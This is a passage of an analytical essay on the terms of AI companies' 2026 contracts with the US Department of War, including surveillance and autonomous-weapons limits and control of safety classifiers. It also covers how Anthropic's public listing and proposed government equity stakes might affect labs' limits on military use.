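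The exclusion of intelligence agencies wouldn't help, because Special Operations Command isn't one. Laperruque also asks whether the National Security Agency could have another part of the department run a task for it. It is also unclear what the exclusion covers. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, first said it covered work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action. Fortune (2026) noted that only some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work falls under Title 50, so that definition would not exclude the rest. The later statement excludes whole agencies. The Intercept (2026) could not tell whether that statement was part of the binding contract, and Mulligan told one critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

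### Who decides what the model refuses?

OpenAI trusts its "safety stack", the classifiers and other software it runs around the model, more than the wording of its agreement. This is almost the reverse of Anthropic's old arrangement, in which two firm bans applied to a system that Anthropic couldn't observe. If OpenAI's classifiers blocked the search for visitors to the mosque, the meaning of "tracking" would matter much less.

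But the safety stack might also block a lawful use, and the published clauses don't settle whether OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safeguards would then prevail over the department's right to all lawful uses. Hegseth's January memorandum suggests the department would insist on its right. Sam Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That bargaining position would be weaker if a rival had a better model.

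The department tried to limit refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act produced a version of OpenAI's contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was the department's draft, and that the department agreed to remove the language after OpenAI rejected it. The department also calls the document a draft, but it isn't marked as one, and the request had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. A separate paper shows that both sides signed an expanded version with the same number on 6 February. Releasing that version in full would show whether the language was removed.

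The same lawsuit led to the release of an amendment dated 27 February, described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the armed forces, including at combatant commands, which run military operations. The government redacted all of its "System Oversight" section, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff may stop a use they think breaks the contract, or only report it. OpenAI says security-cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", but the engineers' main job is to help soldiers use the system, which makes it awkward for them to police those soldiers.

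OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, but by then the prohibited use would already have happened. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and can expect compensation rather than an order for the government to stop.

OpenAI may not have even those standard procedures. Its 2025 award was a prototype "other transaction" agreement, according to DefenseScoop, and the February document appears to amend it. These agreements fall outside the usual procurement rules, so a supplier has whatever remedies it negotiated. OpenAI hasn't published its remedies. The agreements are also exempt from disclosure on the government's spending website, as the journalist Jack Poulson found when he looked into an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command.

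### Google, xAI and the other signers

Google confirmed its deal on 28 April but did not publish the contract. The Next Web reported a clause naming two purposes that the system "should not" serve, mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons. The clause ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control". Contract lawyers normally use "shall not" to create an obligation. "Should not" reads more like advice, and experts told Nolan it places no enforceable duty on the department.

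The final phrase can also be read as applying to both uses, which would make mass surveillance of Americans acceptable as long as a person supervised it properly. The reported wording doesn't define "appropriate" either. Laperruque notes that Israeli personnel using a targeting system called Lavender spent less than a minute reviewing each target. Unlike OpenAI's published clauses, Google's clause mentions target selection, but its weak verb removes most of the benefit.

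Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, read this as requiring Google to remove a safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's terms were stronger on surveillance and safeguards, but cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract was public and that other clauses might undermine those terms.

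Even less is known about xAI's agreement. *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (Axios, 2026) reports that a defence official confirmed the deal and that xAI did not answer requests for comment. No report mentions any limit beyond legality. Altman told his staff he expected xAI to offer to do "whatever you want", but he was talking about a competitor and may not have seen its contract.

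For the other companies, the main official source is the War Department's 1 May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. It gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions neither surveillance nor autonomous weapons. The companies have different roles. Amazon Web Services and Oracle are best known in this market for cloud computing and Nvidia for chips, while Reflection is a start-up that had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote her letter. Warren asked Hegseth for all eight contracts, and whether he had offered any other company terms that he had refused to give Anthropic.

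| Company | Known limits beyond legality | Control of safeguards | Source of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Conditional limits on autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions; a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans | OpenAI, by its own account | Clauses OpenAI published; redacted contract papers |
| Google | A statement that the system "should not" serve mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | Google, which must adjust them on request | Press reports only |
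| xAI (listed under SpaceX) | None | Unknown | A defence official and press reports only |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | None | Unknown | The department's announcement and press reports |

The companies have differed more visibly in the projects they chose. In February, xAI was competing to write software for autonomous drones. OpenAI's part in a bid was limited to turning voice commands into digital instructions and excluded drone control and target selection, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). That month Google withdrew from what was apparently the same competition, a $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. Two months later, Google accepted a contract that would do little to prevent such a weapons project.

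### What the staff protests changed

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position in the dispute. At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned over the company's agreement. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, which helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Altman admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Within days, OpenAI obtained the surveillance amendment.

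Tillipman attributes the amendment to this backlash and not to any legal review. The timing supports that, though the effects of the staff and customer backlash cannot be separated. The February clauses also did not mention purchased data, which gave the protesters a specific omission to complain about.

Google's employees had less success. By the day before Google confirmed its deal, more than 580 had signed a letter to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan a week later that about a thousand had signed, and that the letter was the main organised opposition. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the contract, and called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, and no report indicates that it changed any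 of the contract's terms.

Part of the reason may be that many employees did not know what was happening. The anonymous researcher said Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating, or that it had signed. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven said Google had since closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs and cost-cutting, the former employee said, had also left tech workers with less leverage and made it harder for them to organise. Google could also point out that other companies had already accepted the same standard, and that the one lab to refuse was in court over its exclusion. By comparison, Google lost one contract when it refused the Pentagon in 2018.

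OpenAI was more exposed than Google. It had publicly endorsed Anthropic's red lines before signing, so critics could compare the clauses it signed with its own promises. ChatGPT users could also switch to Claude in a few minutes. Google gave its critics less text to examine and attracted less attention.

### Safeguards in the room

OpenAI defends its decision by arguing that a lab can do more as a supplier than as a critic. It keeps its classifiers running, has researchers with security clearances near the work, and can raise problems directly with officials. The 2025 contracts give this argument some support. The Intercept found that all four original contractors, including Anthropic, were to advise the department on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and join simulated exercises with officials. Google was to teach seminars on responsible AI. If OpenAI's account of the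 "minimal refusal rates" draft is right, the company also persuaded the department to drop a demand that would have weakened its safeguards.

Being consulted gives a lab no control over operations, as Altman acknowledged when he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the advisory role itself. She argues that a company has a conflict of interest when it forecasts the dangers of its own products, and that the department should rely on independent assessments.

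Other critics say the safeguards mostly restate the law. A source quoted by The Verge, and cited in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, said OpenAI's terms permit anything "technically legal". Laperruque adds that the laws OpenAI cites did not stop the government from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade. The criticism is largely right about the weapons clause, which adds little to the department's existing restrictions on itself. It is too harsh on the March amendment, which restricts purchases that the government considers legal. It also does not address the safety stack, which could block a lawful request if OpenAI controls it.

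OpenAI's protections did not become a minimum for the industry. OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab and hoped its agreement would create a pathway for others. Two months later, Google signed terms that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, described to Nolan as "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. The department now had a major supplier that had reportedly agreed to change its safety settings when asked.

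## Does selling shares to the public weaken the limits?

Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public while it was suing the government over its exclusion from defence work. On 1 June 2026, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before such a sale (Anthropic, 2026). It filed the public version on 26 October, a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion.

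Investors were not put off. *Anthropic IPO*, Bercea's consumer guide based on the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 and sold 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion for shares sold by the seven co-founders. With the banks' extra shares and a private sale to seven technology companies, the total was about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The stock closed at $97.17 on 19 November, its first day of trading, and at $88.91 the next day, when technology shares fell worldwide (Semblen's *Anthropic IPO filing and pricing*).

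### What Anthropic told investors

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the company's roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. It said customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. The filing also covers the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act.

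Anthropic told investors that its stance on AI safety could cause trouble beyond the Pentagon, including "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Nolan includes possible nationalisation among the political risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the filing may have left out a worse possibility, that the government takes control and pays far less than the market value. Investors who worry about that have a reason to want good relations with Washington, whatever they think of surveillance.

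On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic tells buyers about its duties as a public benefit corporation. It also warns that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Buyers therefore can't easily claim later that they weren't told profit might come second. But Mowshowitz thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

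### What a listed company has to reveal

A listed company must publish quarterly and annual reports, and must report some events within four business days. Whether it must disclose a fact often depends on whether the fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. These rules have already led Anthropic to disclose some information about its safety framework. In an amended filing on 2 November, the company added that it "may imminently meet" its definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

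The rules are much less useful for finding out about a single defence contract. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October. A contract the size of its old Pentagon agreement, spread evenly over two years, would bring in:

$100 million ÷ $81 billion ≈ 0.12% of annualised revenue.

A company could reasonably treat that as immaterial, and it doesn't have to announce contracts it signs in the ordinary course of business. If it must file a contract, it can usually black out sensitive terms that are not material. SEC rules also keep classified information out of public filings.

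As a result, investors are more likely to hear about the costs of keeping a limit than about a decision to drop one. If a lab refuses the Pentagon and the government retaliates, the damage may be large enough that the lab has to tell investors, but a lab that quietly drops its ban on mass surveillance and keeps the customer may have nothing to report.

Disclosure law makes it riskier for a lab to lie to investors. Anthropic could stay silent about a classified contract, but it could not safely tell investors that it prohibits mass surveillance of Americans if the contract allowed it. Proving the lie would be difficult, since the evidence would be secret and the government could try to keep it out of court.

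### Where investors can apply pressure

Anthropic designed its share classes to keep outsiders from outvoting the founders and the trust. They do that well, but investors have other ways to influence a company.

| Channel | Do the share classes block it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Yes, while the founders' Class F share exists | Protest votes |
| Share price and staff pay | No | Investors can sell, which makes employees poorer |
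| Lawsuits over a falling price | No | Buyers can sue over misleading statements |
| Need for more capital | No | Investors and lenders can refuse money or set terms |
| Business partners who own shares | Only their votes | Partners keep their rights under supply and financing contracts |

KSL reported that Class A holders have at most 49.9% of the general vote and that the founders' majority extends to shareholder proposals. If 60% of Class A votes favoured a proposal to accept the Pentagon's terms and the founders voted their Class F share against it, the proposal would get at most 29.9% of the total vote (0.6 × 49.9%) and fail. The published percentage would make support among Class A holders look much smaller than it was, though anyone could work out the actual figure.

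The non-voting Class N shares held by Amazon, Google and other partners generally become voting Class A shares if the partners sell them to an unrelated buyer. This wouldn't threaten the founders' control either, because all Class A shares together would still have 49.9% of the vote. It would only change how that 49.9% is divided among Class A shareholders.

A falling share price takes no cash out of the company, but it reduces the wealth of the people who run it. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, so each would lose $2.4 billion on paper if the price fell by $10. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still personally lose about $480 million. They can't sell most of their shares until late 2027, or until the company reports its third-quarter results for that year, if that comes first.

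Bercea reports that directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. They can sell more in stages, and the restrictions on selling end for most of them by 17 May 2027 at the latest. So for up to six months after the listing, many employees will be waiting for a date when they can sell. Even staff who agree with the limits on military and government use would find this an unpleasant time for management to start a dispute with the government.

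Anthropic's employees already had valuable stock before the listing, and the company refused the Pentagon anyway. But a private company's valuation changes mainly when it raises money or arranges a share sale, while staff at a listed company can see within minutes how much a presidential threat has cost them. They may also blame a drop in the share price on the wrong cause. Anthropic's stock fell 8.5% on its second day of trading during a general market decline, with no new Pentagon ultimatum.

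**Lawsuits.** Stockholders who want to enforce the duty to balance profit and public benefit need a minimum holding. Investors who say that a company misled them don't. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. If the shares were worth $63 when they sued, the most they could claim, assuming every share from the offering qualified, would be:

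($83 − $63) × 1.127 billion shares ≈ $22.5 billion.

A real award would almost certainly be far smaller, because Anthropic could argue that the price fell for other reasons. A suit over refusing a defence contract would also be weak, because Anthropic described the dispute in its filing. The filing's long list of risks therefore protects the company's freedom to refuse such contracts.

The lawsuits could also weaken limits by encouraging lawyers to make them vague. If a lab promises investors it will "never" support autonomous weapons, plaintiffs can compare that clear statement with its conduct. A promise to act responsibly is much safer legally, because courts usually consider such language too general to mislead anyone. At the Nasdaq opening bell, Amodei promised to pace AI development, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. It would be hard to prove that he had broken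 that promise.

### The next bill

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two share sales, after fees and excluding the founders' proceeds, Zinner reports. It had already held $131.65 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Against this, it has committed to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Ignoring what it has earned and spent since June, the money covers:

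($117 billion + $131.65 billion) ÷ $900.9 billion ≈ 28% of the commitments.

The remaining $650 billion or so has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, so the new money alone would cover more than a year and a half of payments at that rate. But Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, point out that the deals can't be cancelled and much larger payments come later.

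Anthropic's fixed computing costs probably put more pressure on the limits than any shareholder vote. A lab with flexible costs could lose some customers over a principle and shrink for a year, but Anthropic would have to pay for its computers whether or not it had customers to use them. If the government drove away a large part of its business, Anthropic would need more capital when its stock was least attractive. It could still offer new investors shares without votes, but nothing in the charter prevents them from declining to invest until the dispute is over.

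Most of this problem would exist even if Anthropic had not gone public. It signed many of the computing contracts while it was private, and the share sale gave it more time to pay for them. Going public also lets it raise money from thousands of investors, who would find it harder than a few large backers in a private round to agree on a demand.

### Partners with shares and Pentagon contracts

The seven companies in the private sale were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft also have agreements to supply AI for the Department of War's classified networks, as does Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic.

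None of these companies can vote its shares on general matters, but their contracts matter more. Broadcom, for example, supplies computing equipment, offers financing to help Anthropic pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of stock. Such contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Google's $10 billion purchase counted towards money Google had already agreed to provide, and Anthropic can request another $10 billion if it meets the conditions. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

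Anthropic's partners don't all have the same interest in a Pentagon dispute. Google gains when Anthropic is excluded from defence work, but it also owns 13.4% of the company. The offer price valued Anthropic's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion and Google's stake at roughly $147 billion. Google would lose far more from a collapse in Anthropic's business than it could earn by replacing Claude on one military contract. SpaceX's AI subsidiary sells Grok to the Pentagon in competition with Claude, but it also has contracts to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity.

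The government could exploit these relationships without a shareholder vote. Hegseth's boycott, read literally, would have covered Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Anthropic could not train or run its models for long without its suppliers. The share classes offer no protection against this, though Judge Lin's ruling does for as long as it stands.

### Listed companies without a trust

At most listed companies, shareholders can put a proposal about military or surveillance work on the ballot at the annual meeting. Such proposals are usually advisory, so management can ignore them even if they pass. At Alphabet, Page and Brin can defeat one by themselves. Amazon and Microsoft have no founder with a majority of the votes, so outside investors could pass a proposal if enough of them agreed.

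Shareholders seldom agree to ban sales to governments. In 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about Rekognition, its facial-recognition software. One would have stopped sales to governments unless the board concluded that the product did not threaten civil rights, and it received about 2% of the vote. The other asked for an independent study of the risks and received about 28%. Many investors evidently wanted to know more about the risks but didn't want to give up the revenue.

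A year later, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition anyway, during nationwide protests against police violence. Microsoft also cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry in 2025 without needing a shareholder vote. In both cases, public criticism influenced management more than investors had. Shareholders at the two companies also did not stop management from giving up business, though they had more power to do so than Anthropic's public shareholders will have.

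These are only two cases, and both companies had so much other revenue that investors had little reason to object. A lab that earned a third of its revenue from armed forces would be a harder test of the limits.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion before the banks' extra shares, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Elon Musk, like Anthropic's founders, keeps control through special shares, which is one of the parallels behind Lichtenberg's comparison. But this kind of control protects a limit on military use only if the person who holds it wants the limit. SpaceX's AI business had accepted all lawful uses of Grok more than three months before the listing and had dropped its public-benefit status two years earlier. Public investors therefore had no known military limit to weaken, and any who wanted one would have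 to persuade Musk to add it.

OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had submitted its own confidential S-1. It had not decided when to list and said "it may be a while". In early December, EconoTimes still described a listing as potential and reported that OpenAI had cut the valuation it sought from private investors to $1.25 trillion. The company has time to decide what its filing will reveal about its Pentagon contract.

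Going public would not by itself end the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors, though the foundation's 26% stake would shrink if OpenAI issued new shares. A listing would slightly strengthen the limits in one respect, because stockholders could enforce the company's public-benefit duty much more easily. The minimum holding needed to sue would fall to $2 million of stock.

### Can a richer lab afford to refuse?

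Public markets could plausibly erode the limits. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how, if OpenAI released a better model first, analysts could call Anthropic slow and too safe, and investors could turn hostile on its quarterly earnings calls. An executive who has to explain lost sales every three months may look for limits to relax. The military ones would be obvious candidates, since relaxing them could bring back a customer and end a lawsuit.

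*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, argues that the limits began to weaken long before the listing. It traces a series of changes that loosened Anthropic's safety framework, each made at a higher company valuation. After the October 2024 version replaced some numerical thresholds with looser descriptions, SaferAI, an organisation that grades labs' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. The changes did coincide with rising valuations, but that doesn't show that money caused them. Anthropic's valuation was rising so quickly that almost anything the company did would have happened at a higher one.

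The history of military limits doesn't clearly show that stock markets weaken them either. OpenAI was a private company when it removed its ban on military use. Google and Meta were both listed when they relaxed theirs, but their founders could outvote other shareholders. Google had even put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in its 2004 prospectus, Ortutay notes. Founder control left both companies free to keep their limits, but their leaders chose to relax them. This should worry anyone relying on Anthropic's Class F share.

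The opposing view is that a rich lab can afford to lose a customer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, ten times the maximum value of its cancelled Pentagon agreement. Investors knew about the charge and the exclusion but still paid more than the planned price range. They may have cared mainly about Anthropic's growth, but they didn't insist that it settle with the Pentagon first.

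This argument holds for the loss of a contract, but it is much weaker against a threat to the rest of the business, such as the boycott that worried more than a hundred of Anthropic's customers. A 10% fall in the offer price would have erased about $110 billion of market value, more than 500 times the Pentagon agreement's maximum value. A government that wants concessions from a listed lab can use one announcement to threaten the value of shares held by the lab's staff, suppliers and investors, and it will see the effect on the share price the same day.

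Going public therefore seems to make it easier for Anthropic to turn down an ordinary defence contract but harder to resist a government willing to punish it, as in the February dispute. Anthropic's founders still have the votes to refuse again, but doing so would now risk the savings of many people who had no part in the decision.

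## What would change if a government owned part of a lab?

A government can already influence a lab by buying its models, regulating it or threatening its business. In June 2026, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both suggested that the US government should own part of the leading AI companies, mainly to share the profits of AI with the public. But shares can also carry votes, which a government might use to change what a lab lets its customers do.

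### Who proposed what

Trump seems to have got the idea from OpenAI. Sam Altman had reportedly been raising it with the administration since early 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to households. On 5 June, Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Deutscher (2026), *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. He expected to meet all the big AI developers the following week.

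Trump's talk of government equity surprised some of the developers. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported four days later that nobody had scheduled a meeting and that some companies had not taken part in any talks.

Trump's cabinet had not settled where the shares would go. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. A sovereign wealth fund could vote its shares. Trump Accounts may by law hold only broad index funds, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025), so the government would have to either change the law or sell the AI shares and invest the proceeds.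 An index fund's manager normally votes the fund's shares, so Bessent's plan would probably give the government less control.

On 2 July, the Financial Times reported a more specific offer. OpenAI had suggested donating 5% of its stock, worth about $42.6 billion at its valuation of $852 billion, to a fund to which other leading American developers would also give 5% each. The fund would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. The Decoder described the talks as still "conceptual". According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), a deal would probably need an act of Congress. No lab has announced a transfer of shares since.

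Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June, would make the transfer compulsory through a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. A seven-member commission would manage the shares and vote them to "block decisions that hurt the American people", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Trump said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on certain economic issues, but Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

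### How the companies responded

Few companies shared OpenAI's enthusiasm. Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta were cool towards the idea, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he had not discussed it with the White House. Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation.

Anthropic's position is less clear. An unnamed source told Reuters in July that the company and the administration had not discussed a stake, and Anthropic declined to comment. But Anthropic has raised the general idea in its policy papers. Fortune (2026) reported that a framework the company published in June lists "sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing mechanisms" among the possible responses to unprecedented unemployment. An earlier Anthropic paper suggested using sovereign wealth funds to give citizens stakes in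 AI revenues. The official summary of Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, cites this as something Anthropic "proposed", although Anthropic had cautioned that the ideas did not necessarily represent its positions. Discussing a fund for a future economic crisis is also very different from offering the government part of the company now.

### Owning a company and controlling it

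Owning part of a company gives the owner a claim on its value but not necessarily control over its decisions. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic but no general vote, while the trust elects most of the directors without holding a stake. A government's power would therefore depend more on the terms of its shares than on their number.

| Form of holding | Claim on the company's value | Power over decisions | Use against a limit on surveillance |
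|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Yes | None on general matters | None directly |
| Ordinary shares | Yes | Votes on directors and proposals | Little, unless the holding is large enough to change the board |
| Board seat | None by itself | One director's vote, and access to board papers | The director can vote against the limit and learn how firmly the lab will defend it |
| Golden share (one share with a veto over named decisions) | Usually none | Can block those decisions | Depends on the decisions named |

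The Trump administration has tried two of these forms. In August 2025, it converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake, worth about $8.9 billion at the agreed price. The shares were ordinary, but the government got no board seat or special right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. If a lab made the same deal, the government would usually have to vote with the directors who had chosen the lab's limits on military and government use.

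Intel's agreement also lets the government buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business within five years. Intel could still sell the business, but if its stock was worth more than $20, the government's discounted purchase would reduce the value of other shareholders' stakes. A government could write a similar penalty into an agreement with a lab, to apply if the lab refused to supply the armed forces.

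*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) lists US Steel alongside Intel among the government's significant holdings. The government owns almost a tenth of Intel, but in US Steel it has only a golden share, which carries no claim on profits. It received the share in June 2025, when Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production abroad or cut the investment it promised, among other things. The government can also appoint one director. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened to use its veto. The golden share therefore gave the government more say over a factory than its Intel stake would have.

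A veto is less useful for removing a limit, because it can only block a company's actions, and lifting a surveillance ban requires the company to act. The government could withhold consent for something else, such as a merger or a data centre abroad, until the lab agreed to lift the ban. It could also insist on a clause that requires its consent before the lab refuses a federal order. The same kind of share could protect a limit if weakening it were one of the decisions that need the government's consent, but only while the government wanted to keep the limit.

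Even owning half of a lab might not give the government control of it. According to its summary, the bill requires companies to hand over equity "in exact proportion" to what they already have outstanding. American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, points out that the shares must be newly issued. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 more, the fund would own only a third of it (50 ÷ 150). To own half, as Sanders intends, the fund would need 100 new shares.

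Suppose Anthropic matched every ordinary Class A share with a new one for the fund. The fund would then have half the Class A votes:

50% × 49.9% ≈ 25% of the general vote.

The founders' single Class F share would still outvote the government's stake. The summary has no rule for splitting a class that contains one share, so Congress would have to override the charter to give the commission the blocking power Sanders describes. Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* presented an earlier version with equal government representation on each board, a much more direct route to control.

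### A 5% owner wants a limit removed

Suppose the US government owns a smaller stake, 5%, in a lab that bans mass surveillance of Americans, and the Department of War wants the ban removed. The government holds ordinary shares and has not promised to vote with the board.

At Anthropic, Amazon and Google hold 28% of the company in non-voting stock, so at most 72% of it can be Class A. The government's share of the general vote would be about:

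(5 ÷ 72) × 49.9% ≈ 3.5%.

The figure would be slightly higher after accounting for other partners' non-voting stock, but it still wouldn't matter, because the founders and the trust choose the directors between them. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints all the directors, so the government's votes could not elect any.

The department has already gained more through its purchasing power than these votes could give it. OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed to let it use their models for any lawful purpose without a government shareholder pressing them to.

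A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would also have more than enough stock to sue over the directors' balancing duty. It would probably lose, but a government lawsuit is unpleasant even for a company that expects to win. Delaware law lets stockholders inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose, and the government might use that right to find out how the board had discussed the ban.

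Owning shares would also make it more expensive for the government to punish the lab. If a boycott cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the public's stake would lose:

10% × $42.6 billion = $4.26 billion.

That is about 21 times the maximum value of Anthropic's cancelled Pentagon agreement. In theory, the loss should make officials hesitate. But it would fall on a fund for households rather than the Secretary of War's budget, so Hegseth could still decide that winning the dispute was worth it.

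A board seat would give the government more influence than the 5% stake. On Anthropic's board, a government director would need the votes of three other directors to remove the ban, but would see board papers and might know before a negotiation which concessions management would make. A serving official would probably have a conflict of interest when the board voted on a government contract, and might have to leave the room. The company could ask for an independent director instead, who would owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, including those who disagreed with the government.

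### Owner, customer and regulator

The government's three roles give it different interests in the same limit. As a customer, the Department of War wants as few restrictions as possible. As a shareholder, the government wants the lab to earn money, which could lead it to support or oppose the limit. A defence contract brings revenue, but consumers boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI signed one. As a regulator, the government is supposed to protect citizens' privacy and public safety even when that reduces the lab's sales.

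In June 2026, Lutnick came close to holding two of these roles at once. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, over concerns about their safeguards, and lifted them within weeks. Trump had put Lutnick in charge of the controls, and Lutnick was also arguing for a fund to hold AI companies' shares and had negotiated government stakes in other companies. There is no evidence that he offered to lift the controls in return for stock. Still, a company in Anthropic's position would find it hard to treat a request for shares as voluntary, and Semafor's reporter thought the controls could become a "stepping stone" to government ownership.

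Decisions on releasing models raise a similar problem. When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios noted that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. If officials delayed a dangerous model and OpenAI's value fell by 5%, the public fund would lose about $2.1 billion on paper. An official might approve the model to protect the fund, or might delay it longer than necessary to avoid looking biased.

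A government that owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic would profit if its contracts went to OpenAI, and even an honest procurement decision would look suspicious. OpenAI has suggested that every leading lab contribute, and equal stakes in all of them would mostly remove the incentive to favor one. But they would also give the government a reason to oppose any rule that made the whole industry less profitable, which is close to Zuckerman's worry that a fund might protect AI companies from regulation.

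### States that already invest

Foreign governments already own parts of American labs through their investment funds. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had raised nearly $50 billion and was putting it into OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centres. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic again in 2026. AsianInvestor's *PIF concentrates US equities in SpaceX as AustralianSuper confronts AI shifts* reported in November 2026 that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had concentrated its American shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI.

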